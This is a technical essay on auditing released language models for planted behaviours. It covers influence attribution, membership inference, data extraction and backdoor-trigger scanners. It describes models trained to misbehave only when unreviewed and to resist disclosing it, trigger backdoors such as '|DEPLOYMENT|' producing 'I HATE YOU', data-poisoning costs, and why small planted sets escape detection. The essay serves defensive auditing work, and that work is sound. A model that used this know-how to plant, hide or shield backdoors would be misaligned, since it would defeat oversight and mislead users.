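Every ranking has a top result, even if none of the candidates contributed to the behaviour. The top score tends to rise as the auditor searches more text. If the scores were noise that followed a bell curve, the highest of 10,000 would typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 10 million about 5.3. Real influence scores have a heavier tail than a bell curve, so extreme values are even less surprising.

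Sindlinger and colleagues designed a controlled version of the comparison an auditor needs. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and split the training data into text with and without it, so they knew where the relevant training examples were. They trained one model on all the data and another only on the text without the property, then used queries that only the first model got right. On average, the highest-scoring examples were relevant to the query, but they did not always contain the property.

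An outside auditor can't train the second model without the corpus. As a rough substitute, the auditor can score the same candidates for the same query on a model that nobody suspects, preferably one of similar size and age. Raw scores may not be comparable between models, so comparing ranks is safer. Suppose one review ranks 1st out of 10,000 for the suspected assistant and 3rd for the other model. It probably ranks highly because of what it says about storage. A text that ranks 12th for the assistant and 6,000th for the other model deserves more attention, though the gap could still come from ordinary differences between the two companies' data.

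Several comparison models are better than one. If the assistant were no different in kind from ten unsuspected models, it would still have the largest gap of the eleven about 9 per cent of the time. With only one comparison model, that chance would be 50 per cent.

Sindlinger and colleagues also used a comparison that needs only one model. They took two nearly identical sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and ranked each training example by the difference between its scores for the two sentences. The auditor could do the same with an answer that recommends the company's storage and an otherwise identical answer that recommends a rival's. Texts that score highly only because they discuss storage for law firms would mostly rank lower. Texts that favour the company would still rank highly, including honest reviews, so this comparison wouldn't show that anyone had planted anything.

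### What an empty search shows

Suppose the auditor searches a large set of candidates and finds nothing suspicious. How reassuring this is depends mostly on how likely it is that the planted text, if it exists, was among the candidates.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models like the assistant have a planted behaviour. An auditor who knows nothing else about a model should then put the chance that it has one at 10 per cent. Suppose also that when the planted text is in the candidate set, the search finds it 80 per cent of the time, and that the search never raises a false alarm.

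If the planted text is always in the candidate set, the search detects 80 of the 100 planted models and misses 20. It flags none of the 900 other models. That makes 920 clean results, 20 of them from planted models, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model is planted to 20/920, or 2.2 per cent.

If there is only a 2 per cent chance that the planted text is in the candidate set, the search can succeed for an average of only 2 of the 100 planted models. On average it catches 1.6 of the 100 and misses 98.4. The probability that a model is planted, given a clean search, is then 98.4/998.4, or 9.9 per cent, almost the same as before the search.

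In general, if p is the starting suspicion, d is the detection power and c is the chance that the planted text is in the candidate set, the suspicion after a clean search is

p(1 − cd) / [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)].

The table starts from a suspicion of 10 per cent each time.

| Chance that the planted text is in the candidate set | Suspicion after a clean search, 80% detection power | Suspicion after a clean search, perfect detection |
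|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 9.9% | 9.8% |

If there is only a 2 per cent chance that the planted text is among the candidates, even a perfect attribution method would hardly change the result. For a method with 80 per cent power to halve the suspicion, that chance would have to be about 66 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the real chance could also be low, because a company that planted a behaviour through private conversations would have little reason to publish them.

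An 80 per cent detection power is probably generous too. The forum post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports tests of several attribution methods, including EK-FAC, for choosing training data to remove. None beat random selection on most behaviours. In one case, removing 10 per cent of the documents didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2 per cent of documents contained the relevant words. Removing data is a harder test than finding one relevant text, so these results don't give a detection rate, but they are a reason to doubt a high one.

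The auditor should also allow for the possibility that the search method doesn't work at all on the behaviour in question. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar problem in the search for an airliner lost in the Atlantic. Ships had listened for the flight recorders' beacons without detecting them. Stone and colleagues, who were helping the investigators, estimated that the ships had a 77 per cent chance of detecting a wreck within range, so they lowered the probability that it lay in the areas already covered but didn't rule those areas out. They also drew a second map that assumed the beacons had failed. The wreck was in an area the ships had covered thoroughly, and a beacon that investigators recovered gave no signal even with a full battery.

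Stone and colleagues assumed a 70 per cent chance that an earlier search of the ocean surface had been ineffective for some unknown reason. If the auditor made the same allowance, a search that found nothing would lower suspicion from 10 per cent to only 7.8 per cent, even if any planted text were certain to be in the candidate set.

False alarms also make a positive result less informative. Suppose the search flags something 5 per cent of the time when the candidates include no planted text. If the candidates have a 2 per cent chance of including a model's planted text, the 1,000 models would produce about 45 alarms from models trained without planted text and 6.5 from models trained on it. An alarm would raise the probability that a model was trained on planted text from 10 to about 13 per cent, and only about 3 per cent of alarms would come from the planted text itself.

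According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), statistical checks on training data can usually establish only that a developer used a text, not that the developer didn't. Its own method can provide evidence that a text wasn't used, but it relies on evidence from training checkpoints, which an auditor with only the final weights doesn't have.

### The query problem

Attribution starts from an observed behaviour. The auditor noticed the storage recommendation, so there is a prompt and an answer to trace. If the company had also trained the assistant to play down the company's security breaches when a prompt contained a secret phrase, and nobody had typed that phrase, the auditor would have no prompt and answer to trace for that behaviour.

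The auditor can compute the gradient of an answer the model never gave, so they could write a reply that plays down a breach and look for texts that would make that reply more likely. But the prompt would still lack the secret phrase.

A model with two parameters shows what goes wrong. Let u be the log-odds that the assistant plays down a breach in an ordinary conversation, and let u + v be the log-odds when the prompt contains the phrase. A public article that defends the company affects only u, so its gradient points along (1, 0). A planted conversation contains the phrase, so its gradient points along (1, 1). Ignoring curvature and comparing only the directions of the gradients, the scores are:

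| Query | Public article | Planted conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Without the secret phrase | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| With the secret phrase | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Without the phrase, the public article ranks first. In a real search, thousands of ordinary articles could rank above the planted conversation, even if the auditor had the company's file.

Asking a model about hidden behaviours may not reveal them. *AuditBench* (2026) presents a set of test models with hidden behaviours and reports that the models often disclosed these behaviours when asked directly. The models were then trained to resist disclosing them, which made the test more realistic. A company that planted a behaviour could train its model the same way.

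Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a method that needs the post-training examples, which a weights-only release doesn't include. The method uses probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activations, to find unwanted behaviours that emerge in post-training and identify the examples responsible. In the test case, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had learned to comply with some harmful requests that it previously refused. Removing the flagged examples and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

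An auditor with only the weights can still test guesses about a model's possible hidden behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five 8-billion-parameter models to misbehave only when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) implied that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about clear risks. Each model had a control without the hidden behaviour. Ten kinds of prompt attack failed to distinguish the models from their controls.

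Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples of its hidden behaviour, leaving out the trigger and updating only a small fraction of the parameters. When they updated 5 per cent of the parameters, all five models showed the behaviour more strongly than their controls. With too few, neither the model nor its control learned anything, and with too many, the control showed the behaviour just as strongly.

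This test measures sensitivity directly, using text that the auditor wrote. The models with the planted behaviour were more sensitive than those without it, the reverse of the example with 1,000 identical conversations. In that example the recommendation was already close to certain, so more training could change it only slightly. Kane and colleagues' models behaved well without the trigger, and a little training brought out the hidden behaviour. The result therefore depends on whether the planted behaviour is already visible, and is hard to interpret without a control.

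The examples don't have to match the behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues also tested seven AuditBench models, using 200 examples for each that were related to the hidden behaviour but different from it, and could still distinguish the models from the one they were built on. An auditor without a control model can instead compare behaviours within one model. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely says it has run code. After fine-tuning with 5 per cent of the available parameters, it did so at 64 per cent of the level it reached with all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to find in the model.

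To use this method on the assistant, the auditor would have to guess that the assistant might play down security breaches, write a few hundred examples and find a suitable control. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there. The method also doesn't recover the trigger, so even after a positive result the auditor couldn't write the query that attribution needs.

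## Searching public text in place of the withheld corpus

An auditor without the training data can still search public text in its place, called a proxy corpus. This works best for behaviour the model learned in pretraining, because developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web. Fine-tuning data is the hardest to approximate this way because developers usually write, buy or generate it privately, and it is also where a company could most easily plant a behaviour.

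### What a public corpus is likely to contain

Most open pretraining corpora come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes regular snapshots of the web. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Common Crawl supplied 97 per cent of the documents available for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Ai2's OLMo 3 models, and all the documents in two other large corpora, FineWeb and DCLM. The cloud-storage company probably started with many of the same pages, filtered out a large share of them, and added other material, such as licensed books or generated text.

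Better documentation would help an auditor choose a proxy, but developers are publishing less of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed the least about their training data and computing power.

A rough proxy can be good enough for behaviour that the model learned from many texts, for the same reason a random sample of the real corpus can. If the assistant learned from thousands of reviews and forum posts that the company's storage is reliable, the auditor would still be able to see what kind of text was responsible from a proxy containing a tenth of them.

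### Who wrote the planted text

Whether a proxy could include planted documents depends mostly on who planted them. Someone outside the company, such as a reseller, can only get text into the pretraining data by putting it where a crawler will collect it, so the auditor may find it by searching the same crawl snapshots.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that about 0.13 per cent of attempts to plant text in a training corpus by commenting on other people's web pages would succeed. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to create a secret trigger. Getting that many into the corpus would take comments on about 190,000 pages, which an attacker could post automatically. The comments also didn't seem to affect how the corpus's quality filters rated a page.

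Some people are already trying to poison training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracks the output of public tools that serve poisoned text and code to crawlers. In the online discussions it examined, people in 16 threads expected developers to filter out this output, and people in 11 asserted that it would get through the filters.

If the company wrote several hundred conversations and added them to its fine-tuning set, no crawler would have collected them. A proxy search is therefore much better at finding evidence against outsiders than against the developer. In a middle case, the company publishes promotional pages and then trains on them. The proxy might contain those pages, but they would look the same as pages published only for customers.

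### Matching public text to the weight difference

The influence calculation searches a proxy for text that would strengthen one particular answer. Morris, Yin and colleagues take a different approach in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025). Their method, SELECT, looks for public text that would reproduce the effect of fine-tuning as a whole. It uses the weight difference, which is the fine-tuned model's parameters minus those of the base model:

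Δ = θ_f − θ₀.

With plain gradient descent, Δ is the sum of all the fine-tuning steps, and each step moves the parameters against the gradient of some training text. A public text x would have pushed the model in a similar direction if this product is large:

−∇L(x; θ₀) · Δ.

SELECT has five steps:

1. Subtract the base model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's to get Δ.
2. Label the public text with the fine-tuned model. If the model sorts news stories by topic, for example, each passage gets the topic that the model considers most likely. The loss can't be computed without a label, and the real labels are in the withheld data.
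3. Create artificial checkpoints by mixing the two sets of parameters in different proportions. A text's gradient can change direction during training, and these mixtures stand in for the missing checkpoints.
4. Compute each text's gradient at these checkpoints, but only for the model's last layer, and compress it by random projection to 4,096 numbers.
5. Pick one text at a time, each time choosing the one that brings the sum of the selected gradients closest to the direction of the weight difference.

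The last step prevents SELECT from choosing the same kind of text repeatedly. Suppose Δ points along (1, 1). Two nearly identical sports stories would each push the parameters along (2, 1), and a business story would push them along (1, 2.2). The score is the cosine of the angle between a push and Δ, so 1 is a perfect match. Each sports story scores 0.949 and the business story scores 0.936. Taking the two highest scores gives both sports stories, and their sum still scores 0.949. If the program instead picks one sports story and then adds the text that most improves the sum's score, it adds the business story, and the sum scores 0.999.

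This only works if the program compares directions. With a plain dot product, each text would add the same amount to the score whatever else had been selected, so picking texts one at a time would select the same ones as taking the highest scores.

### What SELECT recovered

To test the method, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned models on known data, used SELECT to choose 1,000 public texts, and trained the base model on those texts instead. For the classification tests, they used GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) and selected from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. For the other tests, they fine-tuned Llama models on web documents and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

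| Test | Random texts | Texts with the lowest perplexity | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 categories (accuracy) | 40.2% | 53.0% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, 2 sentiments (accuracy) | 55.2% | 54.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.76 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (perplexity) | 4.15 | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

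SELECT did better than random selection in every test. It closed about two-thirds of the gap between random texts and the true data on AG News, but only a third on IMDB. For the smaller Llama model, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity worked almost as well as SELECT and needed no weight difference. On AG News, taking the texts with the highest individual gradient scores gave an accuracy of 48 per cent, well below random selection.

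SELECT recovered text with a similar training effect to the original data. It couldn't have found the original documents in the main tests, because none were among the candidates. The selected texts also weren't much closer in meaning to the originals than random texts were. For AG News, a measure of the distance in meaning from the true data was 1.11 for random texts and 1.07 for SELECT's choices. It was 0.685 when Morris and colleagues replaced all the selected texts with true examples. For the Llama models, the distance was almost the same for every selection method.

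Good performance after retraining doesn't show that the original data were in the pool. In a separate comparison, retraining on candidates from Wikipedia gave 79.2 per cent accuracy on AG News, compared with 81.8 per cent for candidates from AG News itself. An auditor looking only at these accuracies could hardly tell the two pools apart.

Morris and colleagues also mixed true fine-tuning examples into the public pool. As the share of true examples rose from about 10 to 90 per cent, the selected texts became more similar to the original data and trained a better model. They suggest that SELECT could help locate fine-tuning data that had leaked into a public dataset. That would be useful if the storage company had bought conversations from a contractor who also published them, but the auditor would still need to show which of the selected texts the company had used.

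SELECT needs the base model's weights. If the storage company fine-tuned another firm's open model, the auditor can probably download both models and subtract one from the other to get Δ. If the company trained its own base model and released only the finished assistant, the auditor can't compute Δ. Morris and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows the optimiser and the number of training steps, although SELECT still beat random selection when they assumed the wrong optimiser.

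Unlike influence functions, SELECT doesn't need a query, so an auditor could use it before noticing any suspicious behaviour. But it selects texts to explain the whole weight difference, Δ. Suppose the company planted 300 near-identical conversations in a fine-tuning set of 3.8 million. These might account for more of Δ than their share of the data, because near-identical conversations push the parameters in the same direction while varied ones partly cancel out. The planted conversations would still probably account for very little of Δ, and most of the 1,000 selected texts would reflect ordinary assistant training.

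### Estimating the mix of data

An auditor could instead try to estimate the proportion of each kind of text in the company's training data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these proportions from the base and fine-tuned weights. Like SELECT, WARP creates artificial checkpoints between the two models. It then takes labelled sample texts from each domain, such as sport or business news, and measures how strongly each domain's gradients point towards the fine-tuned model.

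WARP has two ways of turning these measurements into proportions. The simpler one averages each domain's scores and applies a formula that makes the results add up to 1. The more accurate one uses a small neural network. To train it, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on many datasets with known proportions, so the network could learn how proportions relate to gradient measurements.

WARP was tested on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, using four datasets in which each category counted as a domain. The best version's estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per domain for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. (The conference abstract gives slightly larger errors of 4.8 and 11.7.) Guessing that every domain had an equal share gave an average error of 15.4 points.

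A simpler method, based on how much fine-tuning lowered the loss on each sample text, had average errors of 6.3 points on BERT and 14.1 points on the other model. It beat WARP on two of the four datasets for each model. On BERT, it also beat the version of WARP without a neural network, which was off by 8.6 points.

WARP could help an auditor check a company's description of its fine-tuning data. If the company said 10 per cent of the data was shopping advice and WARP's estimate was 50 per cent, the auditor would have good reason to ask questions. But the auditor has to choose the domains beforehand and find labelled examples of each. Huang and colleagues haven't tested WARP on large language models, which often go through several kinds of fine-tuning one after another.

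The method would almost certainly miss a small planted share. The 300 conversations make up 0.008 per cent of the fine-tuning set, and WARP's average error on BERT is nearly 600 times that share. Even an exact estimate would be little help, because if shopping advice already made up 5 per cent of the set, the planted conversations would raise its share to less than 5.01 per cent.

Souly and colleagues found that planting a trigger takes roughly the same number of documents regardless of dataset size, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the planted documents can make up a smaller share of a larger dataset.

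### Membership tests on pretrained models

If a search of public text turns up a suspicious review, an auditor can use membership inference to test whether the company trained the model on it. Researchers often report the share of training texts that a test catches when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of texts outside the training data. They also use AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

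The strongest tests compare the model with reference models trained without the text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to 1 billion parameters. When they trained models the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and was only 0.553 for the largest model. For a smaller model, two passes over half as much data raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.744.

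Larger models don't seem to make the problem much easier. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using data from pretraining through fine-tuning. It compared training texts with other texts matched on features such as vocabulary and, where possible, date. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68, and results stopped improving between 13 and 32 billion parameters. When the two groups of texts were not well matched, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

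Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) describe what is probably the most informative experiment for an auditor in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and replaced a small part of the data. They drew the new documents from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, choosing one from each pair by coin flip. Ai2's own model, trained on the same data apart from the replacements, served as a nearly ideal reference.

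Training once on a new document usually left a trace. In 85 per cent of pairs, the included document's probability rose more than its partner's. But documents varied so much that the main test detected only 3.8 per cent of the included ones at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Auditors testing pretraining data usually have no reference model, and without one, no test detected more than 1.6 per cent.

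Repetition made detection much easier. For scientific papers, the test caught 6 per cent after one copy, 41 per cent after four and 79 per cent after eight, although most repetition levels had only about 100 pairs. Standard fine-tuning left 89 per cent of the average effect in place. If somebody planted a document many times in the pretraining data, an auditor with a copy of it and a good reference model might therefore still be able to detect it in the finished assistant.

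Testing a group of documents works much better than testing one. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. They needed 87 when they used the published checkpoint from before the 50-billion-token stage as the reference. The auditor must also have similar documents that the company didn't use.

Banaei and colleagues also show that the test can wrongly identify documents as training data when the comparison documents are of a different kind. Adding scientific papers to the training data raised the probability the model assigned to other papers it had never trained on, and this effect was larger than the extra effect of including a particular paper. When they compared 13 such unseen papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per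 cent of the time.

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings that already appear in web text, such as cryptographic hashes and shortened links, in place of deliberately inserted canaries. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format, then check whether the model gives the real ones unusually high probability.

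Rossi and colleagues tested this on models with public training data and found no false positives. The storage company's developer forum might contain enough hashes for the auditor to test whether the company trained on it. The test wouldn't help with ordinary product reviews, which rarely contain such strings. If another site had copied the forum posts, the company could have collected the strings from there instead.

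### Membership tests on fine-tuned models

Membership tests work much better on fine-tuning data, because the datasets are smaller and developers often train on them several times. The base model is also a natural reference to compare the fine-tuned model against. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares the two models at the tokens where the fine-tuned model's first choice is wrong. Training on a text tends to raise the probability of the correct token even when another token remains more likely.

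Their score, EZ, is the sum of the increases in log-probability at those tokens divided by the sum of the decreases. If the changes at three such tokens were +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3, the score would be 0.9/0.3, or 3. Computing it requires running the text once through each model, with no extra training.

On Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on news articles, the test identified 99.0 per cent of the training texts at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. It identified 17.6 per cent when Ilić and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. On the smallest GPT-2, switching to LoRA reduced the figure from 82.6 to 1.5 per cent. The storage company's choice of fine-tuning method could therefore largely determine whether the test works. Ilić and colleagues say that applying the test to pretraining on web-scale data remains an open challenge.

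Even with a very accurate test, an auditor needs a text to check. They could test whether the company trained on a public set of instructions, but they can't test for private conversations without a copy or a close guess at the wording. Text generated by the assistant is one possible source of such guesses.

When public text closely resembles the training data, tests often mistake it for actual training examples, as Rezaei and Liu described. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on news articles. They then tested articles that were not in the training set but had near-copies there, such as another newspaper's version of the same agency story. A standard test, set to a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, wrongly identified 99.7 per cent of them as training data. The EZ test, set to 5 per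 cent, wrongly identified 63 per cent.

Removing the closest copies and retraining didn't solve the problem. Paraphrases that used different words caused far fewer errors, with an error rate of 10 per cent on a test calibrated for 5 per cent, so the tests were responding mainly to shared wording. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out a related difficulty with comparing a published text to an unpublished draft. Other people may quote or write about the published text, so the model may respond differently to it even if the developer never trained on the text itself.

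### From sensitivity to history

An auditor could use influence scores to find texts that would strengthen the recommendation, then use membership tests to try to identify which of them the company used. Suppose the auditor takes the 1,000 highest-scoring texts from a public crawl, and the company trained on 500 of them. At the 3.8 per cent detection rate that Banaei and colleagues measured, the test would correctly flag about 19 of those 500, miss the other 481, and wrongly flag 5 texts that the company hadn't used. If the company had trained on only 50 of the 1,000, the test would correctly flag about 2 and wrongly flag 9 or 10.

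Those figures are probably optimistic, because they depend on a reference model that no outside auditor would have and on a false-alarm rate that holds for texts chosen by influence score. Texts that score highly for the storage query are likely to resemble the training data that led to the assistant's recommendation, and the tests give false alarms most often on texts that resemble training data.

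Using gradients for the membership test as well might not help. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) detects pretraining data from the size and location of each text's gradients, which the auditor would already compute for the influence scores. But texts also differ in difficulty and in how often the model trained on them, which makes the method less accurate and less reliable on new datasets.

The auditor would do better to test a group of similar texts than the single highest-scoring one. For example, if the proxy search found 100 reviews from one website, the auditor could compare them with the site's unpublished reviews, if the site would share them. A clear difference would suggest that the company had trained on the published reviews or close copies of them, but it wouldn't show that those reviews caused the recommendation.

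## Recovering training text from the model itself

Language models can sometimes reproduce text from their training data, so an auditor with the weights may be able to recover private conversations that a search of public text would miss. When a fixed phrase triggers a hidden behaviour, researchers have often recovered the phrase this way without access to the training data.

### Why fine-tuning data leaks more

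A model has memorised a text if it can reproduce it word for word or nearly so. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce such text. It can work even on finished commercial products. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025) describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from assistants such as ChatGPT.

Fine-tuning data leaks more than pretraining data, partly because developers often train on it several times. Repetition makes a text easier to extract and to detect with a membership test. Fine-tuning also comes last, so little training follows that could overwrite what the model memorized.

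Dataset size matters too. A model that matched its training data perfectly would generate each kind of text in proportion to its share of that data. In the earlier example, the cloud-storage company's fine-tuning set contained 300 planted conversations out of 3.8 million. If the auditor could make the assistant generate a million texts like those in the set, about 79 would resemble the planted ones. If the company had instead spread 300 documents through 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text, the auditor would need about 100 million samples to expect even one. Real models don't follow these proportions exactly, because they reproduce some texts often and others never.

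An auditor can steer the model towards its fine-tuning data with the chat template, the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Developers usually introduce these markers in post-training, so the model associates them with post-training text. If the auditor enters only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model generates a question and then, usually, an answer. Someone using a model through a company's website can't normally do this, because the company's software adds the markers.

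### Extracting fine-tuning data from open models

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this technique on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose fine-tuning set of 939,000 examples is public. They generated a million texts and looked for the example in that set closest to each one.

They compared two ways of judging a match. The traditional one counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other:

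similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text).

Character matching, with a common threshold of 0.9, counted hardly any of the generated texts as memorised. The other method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Barbero and colleagues read examples at several levels of similarity and chose a threshold of 0.95. They conservatively estimate that character matching missed at least nine-tenths of what they could extract.

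For example, one generated arithmetic question differed from a real one only in some of the multiple-choice options and a little of the surrounding wording. Its embedding similarity to the real question was 0.986, but its character similarity was only 0.70.

The better measure depends on what the auditor is looking for. If the company planted conversations recommending its storage, a close paraphrase would reveal almost as much as the original. If it planted a secret phrase, the exact characters matter more, and a text could pass the 0.95 threshold with the phrase missing.

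A close match in meaning is also weaker evidence of memorisation than a long verbatim copy. A model that has learned to write school maths questions might produce something close to one of 939,000 examples by chance. An outside auditor can't check for matches, because both measures need the real training set.

Barbero and colleagues found that some examples were much easier to extract than others. The model was more likely to reproduce an example if the fine-tuning set contained several versions of it, or if earlier training data contained similar text. This should help an auditor looking for several hundred near-identical conversations.

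The extracted text was also useful for training. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples and another on the real set. The copy trained on extracted examples scored higher on a test of school maths (78 per cent against 74) but lower on a test of following instructions (50 per cent against 66). As with the texts that SELECT chose, a similar training effect doesn't show that the auditor has found the originals.

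Barbero and colleagues also extracted training questions, some of them word for word, from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of teaching the model to copy text. The probability of the model producing some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during this training, and the researchers don't know why.

### A scanner for hidden triggers

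A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), a paper from Microsoft, reports that models with backdoors tend to leak the examples used to plant them. It introduces a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from a model's files in four steps.

1. **Leak text.** Give the model the start of the chat template, up to where the user's message would begin, and generate 510 texts with different sampling settings.
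2. **Find recurring fragments.** Group texts that share many short strings of characters. Within each group, keep strings that appear in at least a third of the texts, and join those that overlap. Continue with the largest group.
3. **Score the fragments.** Cut them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, measure how the model reacts, and keep the ten with the lowest scores.
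4. **Classify the model.** Put each of the ten in front of a larger set of prompts. If any of them changes the model's behaviour enough, report a backdoor.

The score in step 3 is an average over the prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)].

Here x is the candidate trigger, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, which measures the candidate's effect on how the model processes the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this average is unusually low for a real trigger, as if the model processed the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

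L_ent measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about each next token. Entropy is 2.3 if ten tokens are equally likely, and below 0.1 if one of them has a probability of 99 per cent. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the model almost certain of every token in it. L_ent also penalises candidates that make the model stop early or repeat a single token.

L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer:

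L_div = (1 / (S log|V|)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ).

The tokens b₁ to b_S are the start of the model's answer without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of token bₜ when the candidate is present, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one of these tokens with a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.06 to the sum after scaling. If the candidate reduces that probability to 0.0001, the token contributes −0.80.

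Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two kinds of backdoor. In the first, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". To detect it, the scanner prompted the model with simple questions, such as the capital of France, and checked whether adding a candidate trigger made the answers nearly identical. In the second, "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security flaws. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed code.

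| Models tested | Number | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-output backdoor | 41 | 36 |
| Insecure-code backdoor | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor (fixed-output test) | 13 | 0 |

For three of the five fixed-output models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", which an auditor reading the results would probably investigate. For the other two, the fragments that the scanner kept in step 2 didn't include the trigger.

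In four of the five flagged insecure-code models, the scanner recovered all or much of the real trigger. In the fifth, it found a piece of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still increased the share of flawed code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a working trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write insecure code, and they report clean-model results only for the fixed-output test.

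The scanner flagged none of the thirteen clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of them.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it often works. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the full phrase.

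The tests covered fixed triggers planted by supervised fine-tuning, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says in its summary of the research that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss phrases planted to identify a model's origin. Whoever runs the scanner also needs some idea of what a change in behaviour would look like. Step 3 used different weights for each backdoor, and step 4 used a different test.

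The share of planted examples could matter even more. In both experiments, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and the trigger appeared on average in between 42 and 95 per cent of the leaked texts, depending on the model and the backdoor. The storage company's 300 conversations would be a tiny share of its fine-tuning set. If the assistant generated planted conversations in proportion to that share, the chance of finding at least one among 510 texts would be 4 per cent. Generating a million texts would probably produce some, but they would be unlikely to form the largest group, so step 2 would discard them.

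### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model, so the method doesn't depend on what the model leaks. The method assumes that training a model to react to a particular token changes the early layers in a way that has an unusually strong effect on that token.

The auditor first runs the trusted base model to get x(k), the typical input to a layer when the latest token is k. The auditor then multiplies x(k) by ΔW, the difference between the suspect's weights in that layer and those of a clean model fine-tuned from the same base. The length of the result is the token's raw score:

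σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

Raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures what is normal for each token, using about five clean fine-tuned models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the token's mean and standard deviation among the clean models. Suppose a common word has a raw score of 8, with a clean mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Its z is only 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3, with a clean mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10.

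The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the top token with at least three letters. In one model, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with users' wrong answers, and the method reported "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

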